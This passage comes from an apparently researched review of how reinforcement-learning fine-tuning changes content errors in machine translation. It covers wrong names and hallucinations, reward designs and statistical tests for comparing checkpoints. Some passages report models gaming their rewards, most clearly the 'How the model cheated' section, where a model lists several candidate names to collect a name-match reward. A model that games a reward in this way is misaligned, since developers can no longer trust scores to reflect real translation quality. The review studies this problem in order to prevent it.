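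Either of the two training stages could have made the errors worse. The reward is a plausible cause because one of its components was MetricX-24, and learned metrics are known to be weak on names.

In the supervised stage, the model was trained mainly on translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each source text, Google generated 128 translations and used MetricX to help choose the best. If Gemini often got Japanese names wrong and MetricX didn't score those translations lower, the model would have learned the wrong names before reinforcement learning began.

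The second stage combined five rewards:

- MetricX-24, without a reference
- AutoMQM, a model that marks individual errors in the way a human MQM rater would
- chrF, measured against the Gemini translations
- an LLM judge that penalised phrases a native speaker wouldn't use
- a general reward model that covered other abilities, such as following instructions

AutoMQM should in principle have helped with names, because it penalized the marked words instead of the whole sentence. The naturalness judge might have made names worse if a familiar name sounded more natural than the correct one, but this is speculation. Google published no human ratings of the model between the two stages, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed to the errors. The cause is also uncertain because WALAR shows that the same family of metric can do enormous damage or very little, depending on what else is in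 the reward.

The test material could also have exaggerated the effect. Part of it was fiction, in which a character's name may appear many times. Many Japanese names have several possible readings, so a model that consistently uses the wrong one can be penalized many times for a single mistake. That mistake would still be serious in a medical record, where the name identifies the patient.

The result matters for deciding whether to deploy a model, even if we don't know which stage of training introduced the errors. A hospital that replaced Gemma 3 with TranslateGemma because of its average score could have ended up with more wrong names in English translations of Japanese documents.

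### A benchmark made of other models' failures

Seed-X-PPO-7B, a translation model that ByteDance trained with reinforcement learning (PPO), hallucinated on 83.99% of the sources in HalloMTBench, a hallucination benchmark from Wu and colleagues. The best three models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, hallucinated on 33 to 34%.

These rates depend on how Wu and colleagues chose the sources. They used four LLMs to translate about four million English sentences, producing about 16 million translations. Three other LLMs screened the translations for hallucinations, and professional linguists checked the suspicious cases. They confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, roughly one for every 3,000 translations, and these became the benchmark. The hallucination rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for sources of fewer than 50 characters, lowest for those of 100 to 499 characters, and rose again for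 longer texts.

Every source in the benchmark had already caused at least one capable model to fail. The 83.99% failure rate therefore comes from unusually difficult material, so it can't predict how often Seed-X-PPO would hallucinate on a normal set of documents.

The scores can still show that one model handles these sources worse than another, but not why. Wu and colleagues did not test Seed-X before its PPO training. Seed-X-PPO is much smaller than most of the other models, and small open models did worse in general. Every model also received the same general-purpose prompt, which may not suit a specialised model trained on prompts in another format.

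Wu and colleagues compare DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3. V3 had trouble with Arabic, while R1 had a wrong-language failure rate of 87.9% for Vietnamese. They suggest that reinforcement learning may amplify a model's existing tendency to mix languages.

This is plausible, since R1's developers had reported language mixing. But comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1's training also included supervised stages and V3 had received some reinforcement learning too. R1's training also aimed mainly at reasoning in fields such as mathematics and programming, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of training on a translation score.

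Reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably increase language mixing. Ye and colleagues collected reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 to train their own model, and 9.26% contained text in the wrong language. After they cleaned the data and did supervised fine-tuning, the rate in their model's reasoning was 0.04%, and after reinforcement learning it was zero. They worked with only three languages and looked at the reasoning, not the translations.

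### Strength of the causal evidence

The best-controlled experiments mostly measured severe failures that a reader of the target language would notice at once. Professional translators found more wrong names in only one study, and its design can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised fine-tuning. The table ranks the studies, strongest first, by their evidence that reinforcement learning caused content errors in ordinary translation.

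| Study | Evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause | Gross failures | Subtle changes of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (WALAR) | Strong: same starting model and data, with only the reward varied | Wrong-language output rose from 7.67% to 92.43% | A printed example of an invented clause, but no count |
| Li and colleagues (RIVAL) | Fairly strong: reinforcement learning isolated, but GPT-4o judged the results | None reported | Invented content, not counted; judged accuracy fell from 3.28 to 3.06 between the second and third rounds |
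| Ye and colleagues (Translation with Thought) | Moderate: reinforcement learning isolated, but a fall in BLEU can have harmless causes | Copied source words, not counted | Vague paraphrases, not counted |
| *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* | Strong within the game, weak for ordinary translation | Excessively long English messages | English drifted in meaning |
| Finkelstein and colleagues (TranslateGemma) | Weak: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both came before the test | None reported | More wrong names from Japanese into English; total error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4 |
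| Wu and colleagues (HalloMTBench) | Very weak: different models, tested on sources chosen for earlier failures | 87.9% wrong-language failures for DeepSeek-R1 in Vietnamese | Invented details count towards Seed-X-PPO's 83.99%, with no separate figure |

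## Experiments in which training reduced content errors

Training a model on its own outputs has also reduced content errors, sometimes by a large margin. These results need the same scrutiny as the failures, because a model can learn to make errors that a detector misses, just as it can learn to produce poor translations that get high quality scores.

### Recovering from a wrong start

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a small German–English model on medical text and tested it on computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. Two native German speakers judged the translations, counting one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1 to 2% on medical text and 33 to 35% on the unfamiliar text.

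The researchers then fine-tuned the model with minimum risk training, still on medical text, using BLEU to compare four translations of each sentence. On the unfamiliar text, hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another that used label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfidence.

The proposed explanation is exposure bias, the model's lack of training in recovering from its own mistakes. One test sentence, from the Koran, is an instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth. The ordinary model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." It probably started with "Do not" because the source contains a prohibition, then continued with a phrase typical of medicine leaflets. After minimum risk training, the output was "Do not apply to dleugner". This is a bad translation, but "dleugner" is at least an attempt at the German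 word "Ableugner" (denier).

To test the explanation, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. After the first few tokens, the ordinary model gave the two about the same probability, so once it had started a wrong sentence, it had little tendency to return to the content of the source. Minimum risk training widened the gap in favour of the correct translations.

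Tests on familiar medical text alone would have missed the improvement, because BLEU there barely changed, from 58.9 to 58.8. The size of the benefit also depended on how many partial translations the program kept as it worked. Translation programs often keep several and choose the most probable one at the end. When the program kept one instead of four, the ordinary model's hallucination rate fell from 33% to 27%, almost as low as minimum risk training had brought it, although BLEU dropped too.

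Voita and colleagues describe a possible remedy for exposure bias that is simpler than reinforcement learning. It replaces some prefix tokens with random ones during ordinary training, so that the model learns not to rely completely on the prefix.

### Training pairs made from hallucinations

LLMs abandon the source far less often than those small models did, so a developer has to search for examples. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, automated the search for ALMA-7B-R, an LLM that other researchers had already fine-tuned for translation:

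1. The model translated about 25.5 million English news sentences, each into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese.
2. BLASER 2.0-QE, a program that rates how well a source and an output match in meaning, flagged every translation that scored 2.5 or less on its 5-point scale. Native speakers found severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations they checked and 87% of the German ones.
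3. For each flagged sentence, the model produced 40 new translations, and LaBSE picked the one closest in meaning to the source. If BLASER did not flag the new translation, it became the preferred half of a pair and the original became the rejected half.
4. The researchers trained the model on the resulting 16,612 pairs.

They used Contrastive Preference Optimisation (CPO), a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Its basic loss has two terms:

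−log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − log σ( β × log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_θ(y⁻ | x) ) )

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translation, y⁺. The second term widens the gap between y⁺ and the rejected translation, y⁻. Tang and colleagues adjusted the second term according to the difference between the detector's scores for the two translations.

The average share of flagged translations fell from 0.127% to 0.005% on about 473,000 new sentences per language. It fell from 0.273% to 0.030% in French, Italian and Spanish, which were not among the training pairs. General quality initially dropped slightly, from 81.8 to 80.8 on the average of three COMET-type scores. Adding ALMA's original preference pairs to the training data raised the average to 81.6 and left the hallucination rate at 0.005%.

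Both terms of the loss were necessary. The table shows the number of flagged translations in a development set of about 473,000 sentences.

| Target language | Before training | Preference term only | Supervised term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

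The preference term alone worked well in four languages, but in Russian it ruined nearly 18% of the output. This is probably because the term, like DPO's loss, lets both the preferred and the rejected translation become less likely, so worse translations can become more likely. Supervised training on the repaired translations alone made the output worse in three languages, so the model evidently needed to learn from the rejected examples too.

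### One detector for selection and judgement

BLASER was used both to select the training pairs and to evaluate the results. If it misses some kinds of hallucination, the model could have learned to produce those instead, and the measured rate would still have fallen.

Tang and colleagues checked this with a second detector, which counts repeated phrases. It showed a 92% fall in hallucinations, from 0.81% to 0.06%. This is good evidence that the model stopped repeating itself, and repetition accounted for 58 to 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language. But the second detector can't detect invented content in a fluent translation, so the only evidence that those hallucinations also fell comes from BLASER.

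The improvement was also smaller for milder problems. When the researchers made BLASER strict enough to flag about 1% of the original model's translations instead of 0.127%, the reduction was 75% rather than 96%. Many translations near the stricter limit may be acceptable, but subtle content errors are more likely there than among the extreme cases.

One of the paper's examples of success contains such an error. In the English headline, drought plans were stepped up because of water demand. The original model kept repeating a German phrase about increased water availability. The trained model wrote a fluent headline without the repetition, but it attributed the plans to "steigender Wasserverfügbarkeit" (rising water availability), which makes no sense as a reason for drought plans.

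### Rewarding the right name

A reward can also target one kind of error directly. In *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for names with a method called EA-RLVR. They used XC-Translate, a set of English sentences that mention films, books, songs, people, places and other named entities, with accepted translations in ten languages. Many of these names can't be translated word for word. For example, a Jay Chou song has the same Chinese title as a classic medical text, so a literal translation of the song's English title, "Chinese Herbal Manual", is fluent but doesn't identify the song.

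The reward is a short calculation that needs no learned metric:

R = F × L × (0.2 + M)

M is 1 if the translation contains an accepted name and 0 if it doesn't. F is 1 if the model wrote its reasoning and its translation in the required format. L is 1 if the translation is at most twice the average length of the references. If either F or L is 0, the whole reward is 0.

After training on 7,278 examples, Qwen3-14B translated 31.87% of names correctly, up from 23.66%. The test set had 49,606 examples, and none of its entities appeared in the training data. Qwen3-8B improved by a similar amount. Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with COMET as the reward and with supervised fine-tuning.

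| Qwen3-8B | Correct names | XCOMET on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.19% | 74.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.06% | 74.57 |
| Reinforcement learning, COMET reward | 18.94% | 78.32 |
| Reinforcement learning, name-match reward | 29.25% | 75.71 |

This is the clearest evidence that the choice of reward can determine whether reinforcement learning makes a content error more or less common. The COMET reward produced the best general score but the worst translations of names. Metric interference may have inflated its lead on XCOMET, but it can't have affected the name count.

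The model could improve on names it had not seen in training because it could already produce many of them. When the researchers drew 128 translations of each sentence from the untrained model, at least one contained the right name about as often as with the trained model, or more often in some languages. Training mainly made the right name the model's first choice. GRPO suits this task because it strongly reinforces rare successes. If one translation in a group of eight has the right name, it gets a reward of 1.2 and the other seven get 0.2, which gives advantages of +2.65 for the correct translation and −0.38 for each of the others.

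Even after training, Qwen3-14B failed to produce an accepted name in 68% of the test sentences. Accuracy was 44.70% in Spanish but only 17.09% in Thai. Accuracy on names of people rose from 22.40% to 30.71%, which is far too low for a medical record or a court file. Some of these failures are harmless, because the accepted names come from Wikidata, which may lack a correct variant. However, a translation that has the right name but omits a "not" would still receive full marks.

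### How the model cheated when it could

Zhou and colleagues tested whether both of their checks were necessary by retraining without the length limit. The model learned to list possible names instead of choosing one, because a single match earned the reward. For the phrase "Sunday Cont." it wrote one Chinese rendering after another without stopping.

The failed runs had higher average rewards than the successful one. The run that also had a looser format check had the highest reward, and its output degenerated soonest. A rising reward curve is therefore no evidence of better translations. With both checks, output length stayed stable for 1,000 steps. But the length limit still allows a translation twice as long as the reference, which leaves room for a second name, so a developer should also count the candidates in each output.

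### Rewards for terms and coverage

Few organisations have a list of accepted translations for every term that matters. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TAT-R1*, extracted such pairs automatically. A word aligner matches each noun in the source with its counterpart in the reference and in the model's output, and the main alignment reward is

matching noun pairs / (source words + output words)

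The output's length is in the denominator so that the model can't raise the reward by padding. Smaller rewards depend on the order of the nouns and whether the model considers them in its reasoning. The researchers added all these rewards to COMET and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Chinese and English.

The terminology test used 500 English–German sentence pairs, a language combination absent from the training data. The original model translated 53.29% of terms correctly. Training with COMET alone raised this to 54.42%, COMET with BLEU to 54.91%, and COMET with the alignment rewards to 56.42%. With only 500 sentences, the two-point difference between COMET alone and COMET with the alignment rewards could partly be chance. COMET alone slightly improved terms here but made names worse in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, so a developer can't assume that training with a general metric will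 always have the same effect on content errors.

The warfarin sentence shows how narrow the reward is. The source has 12 words and a correct translation has 13, so each noun counts for 1/25, or 0.04. Writing "heparin" instead of "warfarin" would lower the reward by 0.04, enough to outweigh a small stylistic advantage. Writing "50" instead of "5", or dropping "not", would barely change the reward, because neither word is a noun.

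Developers of large translation models have adopted the idea. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) adds the same alignment reward to XCOMET and an LLM's grades because XCOMET may not adequately capture specialised terms. It also reports that models tended to repeat themselves late in training. For the next version, the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes an LLM judge that grades accuracy, including omissions and hallucinations, separately from fluency, consistency and cultural fit. Separate grades help developers see what is going wrong, but the reward combines them into one number, so better fluency could still offset the penalty for omitting a warning.

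Word alignment can also measure whether a translation covers the whole source, as in the repaired reward that Liu and colleagues built for WALAR. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) uses alignment to choose pairs for DPO, preferring the translation with higher coverage. This reduced hallucinations and omissions, mainly in difficult sentences, according to GPT-4's estimates of coverage. Overall, BLEU rose slightly but COMET fell, so a developer who judged the model by COMET might have rejected it even though its translations were more complete.

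### Corrections from a stronger model

Another approach rewards the model for being close to a corrected version of its own translation. Lee, Ye and He (2025), in *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement*, used GPT-4o to make the corrections and compared this method with other ways of training the same Llama model. On M-ETA, a score for correctly translated names, the method reached 29.35%, compared with 28.20% for reinforcement learning towards fixed GPT-4o translations, 27.19% for DPO and 26.56% for supervised fine-tuning.

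A correction stays close to what the model wrote, which makes it easier to learn from but can also preserve content the model invented. In the paper's main illustration, a Korean news item gives the date of an event as the 9th, without a month. The model's draft has "September 9", and GPT-4o's correction repairs the garbled names but keeps "September". The fixed reference correctly has "the 9th". Using this correction as the reference would reward the model for inventing the month.

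Lee and colleagues also list failures of the trained model. It converted a painting's size from 12 × 12 inches to a rounded 30 × 30 cm, and translated the Korean word for copper as "Guri", the name of a city. The second case is less clearly an error than they suggest, because the Korean word can mean either and was the entire source text. They had instructed GPT-4o to adapt names to the target language, which may have encouraged both changes. In medical or legal work, the correcting model should be instructed to leave measurements unchanged and to remove anything the source doesn't support.

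### Gains from a general reward

General quality scores can still be useful rewards, especially for languages that a model translates poorly. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues had more success with shorter runs than with their long Tibetan run, which collapsed. In the shorter runs, they trained two sizes of NLLB-200 (600 million and 1.3 billion parameters) to translate from English into 13 languages. The reward combined COMETKiwi with LaBSE, which they included to discourage fluent but unfaithful translations. Both models' chrF++ scores rose in every language, by about 5 points in Traditional Chinese but only 0.1 in Arabic for the smaller model.

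In a blind comparison of 50 translations per language, people preferred the trained model in 68% of Traditional Chinese cases and the original in 8%. They had no significant preference in Turkish, Bengali or Polish. The Chinese result may have little to do with meaning, because NLLB-200 often mixes Traditional and Simplified characters, and correcting the script would raise chrF++ and please readers. The researchers did not count invented, missing or altered content.

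In Yoruba, the larger model gained 0.12 points on chrF++, but its score on COMET-22, a reference-based metric that was not part of the reward, fell by 0.006. The researchers suspect reward hacking, which is possible because COMETKiwi is less reliable than LaBSE at distinguishing good Yoruba translations from bad ones. But the smaller model's COMET-22 score fell slightly more in Belarusian, by 0.008, and they don't interpret that fall the same way. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's Yoruba score by 0.022. Changes this small are a reason to read the translations, but they aren't enough to establish whether the model exploited the reward.

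### Choosing a reward

The more convincing improvements came from training signals tied to a specific error. The name-match reward changes when the name changes, and pairing a hallucination with its repair gives the model a direct contrast. A general quality score mixes the error with everything else that affects quality. A developer should therefore list the dangerous changes first and then find a signal for each one. None of these experiments rewarded translations for keeping doses correct or preserving negation, so the table's rows for doses and negation are untested proposals.

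| Error to prevent | Training signal | Loophole to close |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug or person | Match with a list of accepted names | The output offers several names |
| Wrong dose or date | Comparison of every number and unit in the source and output | A match inside a longer number, or an extra number |
| Lost "not" or "unless" | Pairs that differ only in that word | The model starts adding negations, so some pairs must reject an added "not" |
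| Invented or repetitive sentence | Pairs built with a hallucination detector | Errors that the detector misses |
| Missing passage | Share of source words with a counterpart in the output | Padding with loosely related words |

The matching rule can determine whether the reward works. EA-RLVR accepts a translation if the right name appears anywhere in it. The same rule would be dangerous for doses, because "5" appears inside "50". A dose check has to compare complete numbers and their units, and it should fail an output that contains a wrong dose alongside the right one, such as "5 mg or 50 mg".

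The next choice is whether a failed check should subtract from the reward or cancel it, as the format and length checks do in EA-RLVR. In the earlier warfarin example, subtracting 0.3 for each failed check gave the tenfold overdose an advantage of −0.50 and the lost negation −1.39. If either failure reduces the reward to zero instead, the results are more even:

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
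| Correct, stilted | 0.80 | +0.95 |
| Fluent, wrong dose | 0 | −1.00 |
| Fluent, correct | 0.84 | +1.05 |
| "Not" dropped | 0 | −1.00 |

Training now pushes equally hard against both dangerous translations, however fluent they are. The drawback is that style hardly matters within this group, since the two correct versions get nearly the same advantage. Cancelling the reward also makes false alarms more harmful. If the check doesn't match "five milligrams" with "5 mg", training will teach the model to avoid a correct translation. Subtracting from the reward is therefore safer unless the check rarely makes mistakes, in which case cancelling is better.

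Mined or handwritten pairs remain the better option for errors too rare to appear in most groups, provided that the loss includes a supervised term to prevent the kind of collapse Tang and colleagues saw in Russian. If the correct word or phrase never appears in the model's samples, the developer should supply it through a glossary or example translations.

Finally, the developer should keep at least one check out of training. It should work differently from the training signal but cover the same errors. A repetition counter, for example, can't detect fluent inventions. The safest choice is to have bilingual reviewers read a sample of translations, including some that the training detector scores as good, because any errors that the model has learned to produce without being detected will be among those.

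## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers can't tell from published experiments whether their own fine-tuned model makes more content errors than it did before. GRPO improved the translation of names with one reward and worsened it with another, so developers have to test their own models. Dangerous errors are rare, so a small or careless test will usually miss them and make the model look safer than it is.

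### Which versions to compare

The developer should keep checkpoints (saved copies) of the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model after reinforcement learning (RL). If the budget allows, a fourth checkpoint is worth making by continuing SFT from the second with as much compute as the RL stage used.

| Comparison | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|
| Base and SFT | Supervised fine-tuning |
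| SFT and RL | Everything in the RL stage, including the extra training |
| SFT and continued SFT | Extra training without a reward |
| Continued SFT and RL | Choosing RL over more SFT at the same cost |
| Base and RL | The whole process, with no way to assign blame |

Google's human evaluation of TranslateGemma compared only the base model with the finished one, so it couldn't show which stage made the translation of Japanese names worse. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, gives separate results for each stage. On one test of sentences translated into English, the average score was 0.725 before SFT, 0.732 after it and 0.741 after RL. These scores are automatic, though, so they are of little use for detecting wrong names or doses.

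Whether RL appears to beat continued SFT can depend on how long the SFT runs. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT on the same source sentences. In Turkish, GRPO gained 0.95 points on chrF++, while SFT gained 0.68 after one pass through the data and 1.80 after three. A developer could therefore make RL look better or worse by choosing when to stop the SFT control. Matching the number of steps doesn't equalize compute, because RL generates several translations per source. In *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025), both methods ran for 5,000 steps, but GRPO used three GPUs and SFT used one.

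All checkpoints should translate the same sources with the same prompt, decoding method and length limit. A prompt from the fine-tuning data may put the base model at a disadvantage, so the comparison should be repeated with a prompt that suits the base model. If the finished product will sample tokens, the test should too, with several outputs per source.

Even a perfect comparison applies only to the checkpoints tested. To attribute a change to RL itself, or to a particular reward, the developer would need to repeat the training with different random seeds.

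### Two test sets, reported separately

The first test set should be a random sample of the documents the model will translate, excluding anything from its training data, to estimate the error rate in normal use. The second should include many names, doses, dates, negations, and very short or long texts, so that the translations contain enough errors to study.

Tang and colleagues found that quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals could make hallucinations much more likely, so the second set should include them too. They also found that the model hallucinated on different sentences in different target languages, so a set that is hard for Chinese may be easy for German.

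The tester should choose the hard examples from the source text alone. If the tester collects sentences that the SFT model got wrong, the RL model can only match it or do better on them. HalloMTBench has a related problem because other models had already failed on its source texts. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) avoids this by scoring passages in Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, before any model had translated them. Passages scored higher if they had rare words and letter sequences, few stock phrases, and little resemblance to other passages. High-scoring passages produced more errors, but the score missed many errors, so it can help fill the second set but can't replace the random one.

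Combining the two sets can reverse the result, as in this invented example:

| Test set | Segments | SFT errors | RL errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,000 | 8 (0.20%) | 16 (0.40%) |
| Enriched | 1,000 | 60 (6.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Combined | 5,000 | 68 (1.36%) | 66 (1.32%) |

A segment here is a sentence or short passage. In the combined row, the model appears to improve slightly, although its errors doubled on ordinary text. With 12,000 random segments and the same error rates, the combined totals would be 84 errors before fine-tuning and 98 after, so the model would appear to get worse. Whether it appears better or worse depends on how many segments of each kind the tester included.

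A tester can combine results from risky and ordinary segments into a sound estimate of the overall error rate if they know how likely each segment was to enter the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this method to measure rare harmful posts. Pinterest samples risky posts more often, then gives each one less weight in the estimate. For translation, suppose 3% of a hospital's sentences contain a dose, and the error rate is 5% in those and 0.1% in the rest. The overall rate is 0.03 × 5% + 0.97 × 0.1%, or about 0.25%. This doesn't work for sentences the tester wrote, because they have no known frequency in real documents.

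### How many segments the test needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the size of a test before running it. For two error rates measured on separate samples, the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of segments per model, and p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after training. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its power).

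By this formula, detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about 11,700 segments per model. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, which is more typical of an enriched set, takes about 1,100. The model that Tang and colleagues started from hallucinated in about 0.01% of its German translations. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 235,000 segments, far more than people could check by hand.

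A model that makes no errors in 3,000 segments could still have a true error rate near 0.1%. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of translating all 3,000 without an error, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. When a test finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of segments.

These calculations assume that the segments are independent, but segments from one document often aren't. A model that misreads a patient's name may repeat the mistake on every page. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

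1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of segments per document and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are. With 20 segments per document and an ICC of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the 11,700 segments become about 34,000. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a more extreme case in a general knowledge test. One comparison between two models needed 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for similarities within each subject. It is much more efficient to take a few segments from each of many documents than to translate a few documents in full.

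### Why the same sources help

If both checkpoints translate the same sources, the tester can ignore every segment that both got right or both got wrong. Only the discordant pairs, where one was right and the other wrong, show which model is better. Here is an invented result for 12,000 sources:

| | RL output correct | RL output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SFT output correct | 11,940 | 36 |
| SFT output wrong | 12 | 12 |

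The SFT model made 24 errors (0.2%) and the RL model 48 (0.4%). RL fixed 12 errors and introduced 36. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for paired data of this kind, compares those two numbers:

(36 − 12)² / (36 + 12) = 12

If training had made no difference, a value this large would occur about once in 2,000 tests. Treating the two sets of outputs as unrelated would put that figure at about once in 200. The 36 new errors are also the first ones to read, because if most of them are lost negations, for example, the developer knows what to fix.

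Pairing saves more segments when the models share more errors. Suppose the rate rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. The test needs about 3,900 segments if the RL model repeats all of the SFT model's errors and adds new ones, and about 7,800 if it repeats half of them, as in the table. If it repeats hardly any, pairing saves almost none. Across 40 comparisons of language models on standard benchmarks, Kotawala found that the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

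The tester can also work out afterwards how small a change the test could have detected. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this approximation, with d as the share of discordant pairs:

smallest change detectable with 80% power = 2.8 × √(d / n)

In the table, d is 0.4% and n is 12,000, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.16 percentage points. It can also detect a smaller change, but is less likely to.

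McNemar's formula becomes unreliable when there are few discordant pairs. Suppose that RL introduced 12 errors and fixed 4 in the earlier sample of 4,000 segments. The formula gives a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The exact test, which treats each discordant pair as a coin toss, gives 0.077. The exact test is safer here, so the apparent doubling could still be due to chance.

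Testing several kinds of error separately, or testing every new checkpoint, raises the chance of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With five kinds of error, the threshold becomes 1% and the required sample grows by about half.

The developer should decide in advance how large a rise is tolerable and release the model only if the whole confidence interval for the rise is below that limit. A non-significant result is not enough to justify release, because a small test can easily miss a real increase. In the 12,000-segment example, the 95% interval for the rise is about 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, so a hospital that tolerates a rise of at most 0.1 points should reject the model.

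### Automatic labels and human checks

Few organisations can pay translators to read 24,000 outputs, so an automatic judge has to do most of the labelling. Its false alarms matter more than they would for a common error. If r is the judge's recall and f is the share of correct translations that it wrongly flags, then

flagged rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

In the 12,000-segment example, a judge with 90% recall that wrongly flags 0.5% of correct translations would flag about 81 SFT outputs and 103 RL outputs. Flags rise by only about a quarter even though errors double, because about 60 of the flags in each group are false alarms.

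*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which rearranges this equation:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

People must label a sample to estimate r and f. When errors are rare, a small mistake in f can greatly change the estimated error rate. If the tester puts f at 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the estimated SFT error rate falls from 0.2% to 0.09%. The tester should also estimate r and f separately for each checkpoint, since training may have changed the model's style in ways that affect the judge.

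Having people check all 184 flagged outputs is simpler and removes the false alarms. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged outputs to look for errors the judge missed, because no formula can correct the results of a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes one batch in which the judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

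For more common errors and for overall quality scores, prediction-powered evaluation makes better use of a small human sample. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between translation systems. In its simplest form, the estimate is

automatic difference on the unchecked segments + average of (human difference − automatic difference) on the checked segments

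Suppose a judge's labels put the RL model's error rate 2 percentage points below the SFT model's on 800 unchecked segments from the enriched set. On another 200 segments, the judge's labels put the RL model's rate 1.5 points lower, but human labels put it 1 point higher. The judge was therefore 2.5 points too favourable to the RL model, and the corrected estimate is −2 + 2.5 = 0.5, meaning the RL model's error rate is 0.5 points higher than the SFT model's. This estimate is very uncertain because people checked only 200 segments, but the correction removes the judge's bias.

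The full method also multiplies the automatic scores by a weight that is lower when the scores are less informative. Gao and colleagues tested it on six WMT datasets. When they used only scores from GEMBA, which prompts an LLM to grade translations, their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. However, the standard significance test gave too many false positives with small human samples. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, was more reliable. The method also doesn't solve the problem of testing for very rare errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 200 human-scored segments will probably contain no errors, so checking every flagged segment is better.

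Human annotators also disagree about which words are wrong. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), their agreement reached an F1 of at most 0.51 out of 1, and it was lower for rare kinds of error. A narrow question, such as "Is the dose the same?", should produce more agreement than a request to mark every error. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues recommend giving all outputs for the same source to the same rater, so that a strict rater affects every model equally. They also found it better to have one person rate each item than to have several people rate fewer items. A second person should still confirm each critical error, since a few mistaken labels could change the result. The raters shouldn't know which checkpoint produced which output.

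### Choosing an independent judge

A judge that shares a model or training data with the reward may give high scores to the same errors that training encouraged. *Index-Translate* (2026) describes translation models trained with a reward that combined XCOMET-XXL, a language check and adequacy judgements from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither XCOMET-XXL nor Gemini 2.5 Flash would be a suitable judge of the results. A different COMET metric would also be a poor choice, because metric interference affects related metrics too.

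A judge can also favour a model that was fine-tuned on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on answers from different LLMs, then had those LLMs judge the results. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judged two versions of Mistral-7B, the win rate each gave the version trained on its own answers was on average 23.6% above the mean of both judges' win rates for that version. The effect was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The experiment used general questions rather than translations, but it is a good reason to exclude as judges the model that supplied the reward or training data, any model derived from it, and other models in its family.

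TranslateGemma illustrates the risk. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the model's scores on MetricX, which was also used in its training, improved in all 55 language pairs of the automatic evaluation. Only the human evaluation, which used different texts, revealed the Japanese name errors.

Complete independence is hard to achieve because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, most translation metrics learn from similar data. A program that compares the numbers in the source and the translation avoids this problem because it has no learned preferences. For other errors, the human-checked sample shows whether the judge favours one checkpoint.

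### What to watch during training

Waiting until training ends to compare the models can waste a lot of computing, so the developer should translate the same few hundred source texts at regular intervals during training, save each checkpoint, and track several signals. The limits below are untested starting points to adjust.

| Signal | Warning sign | Response |
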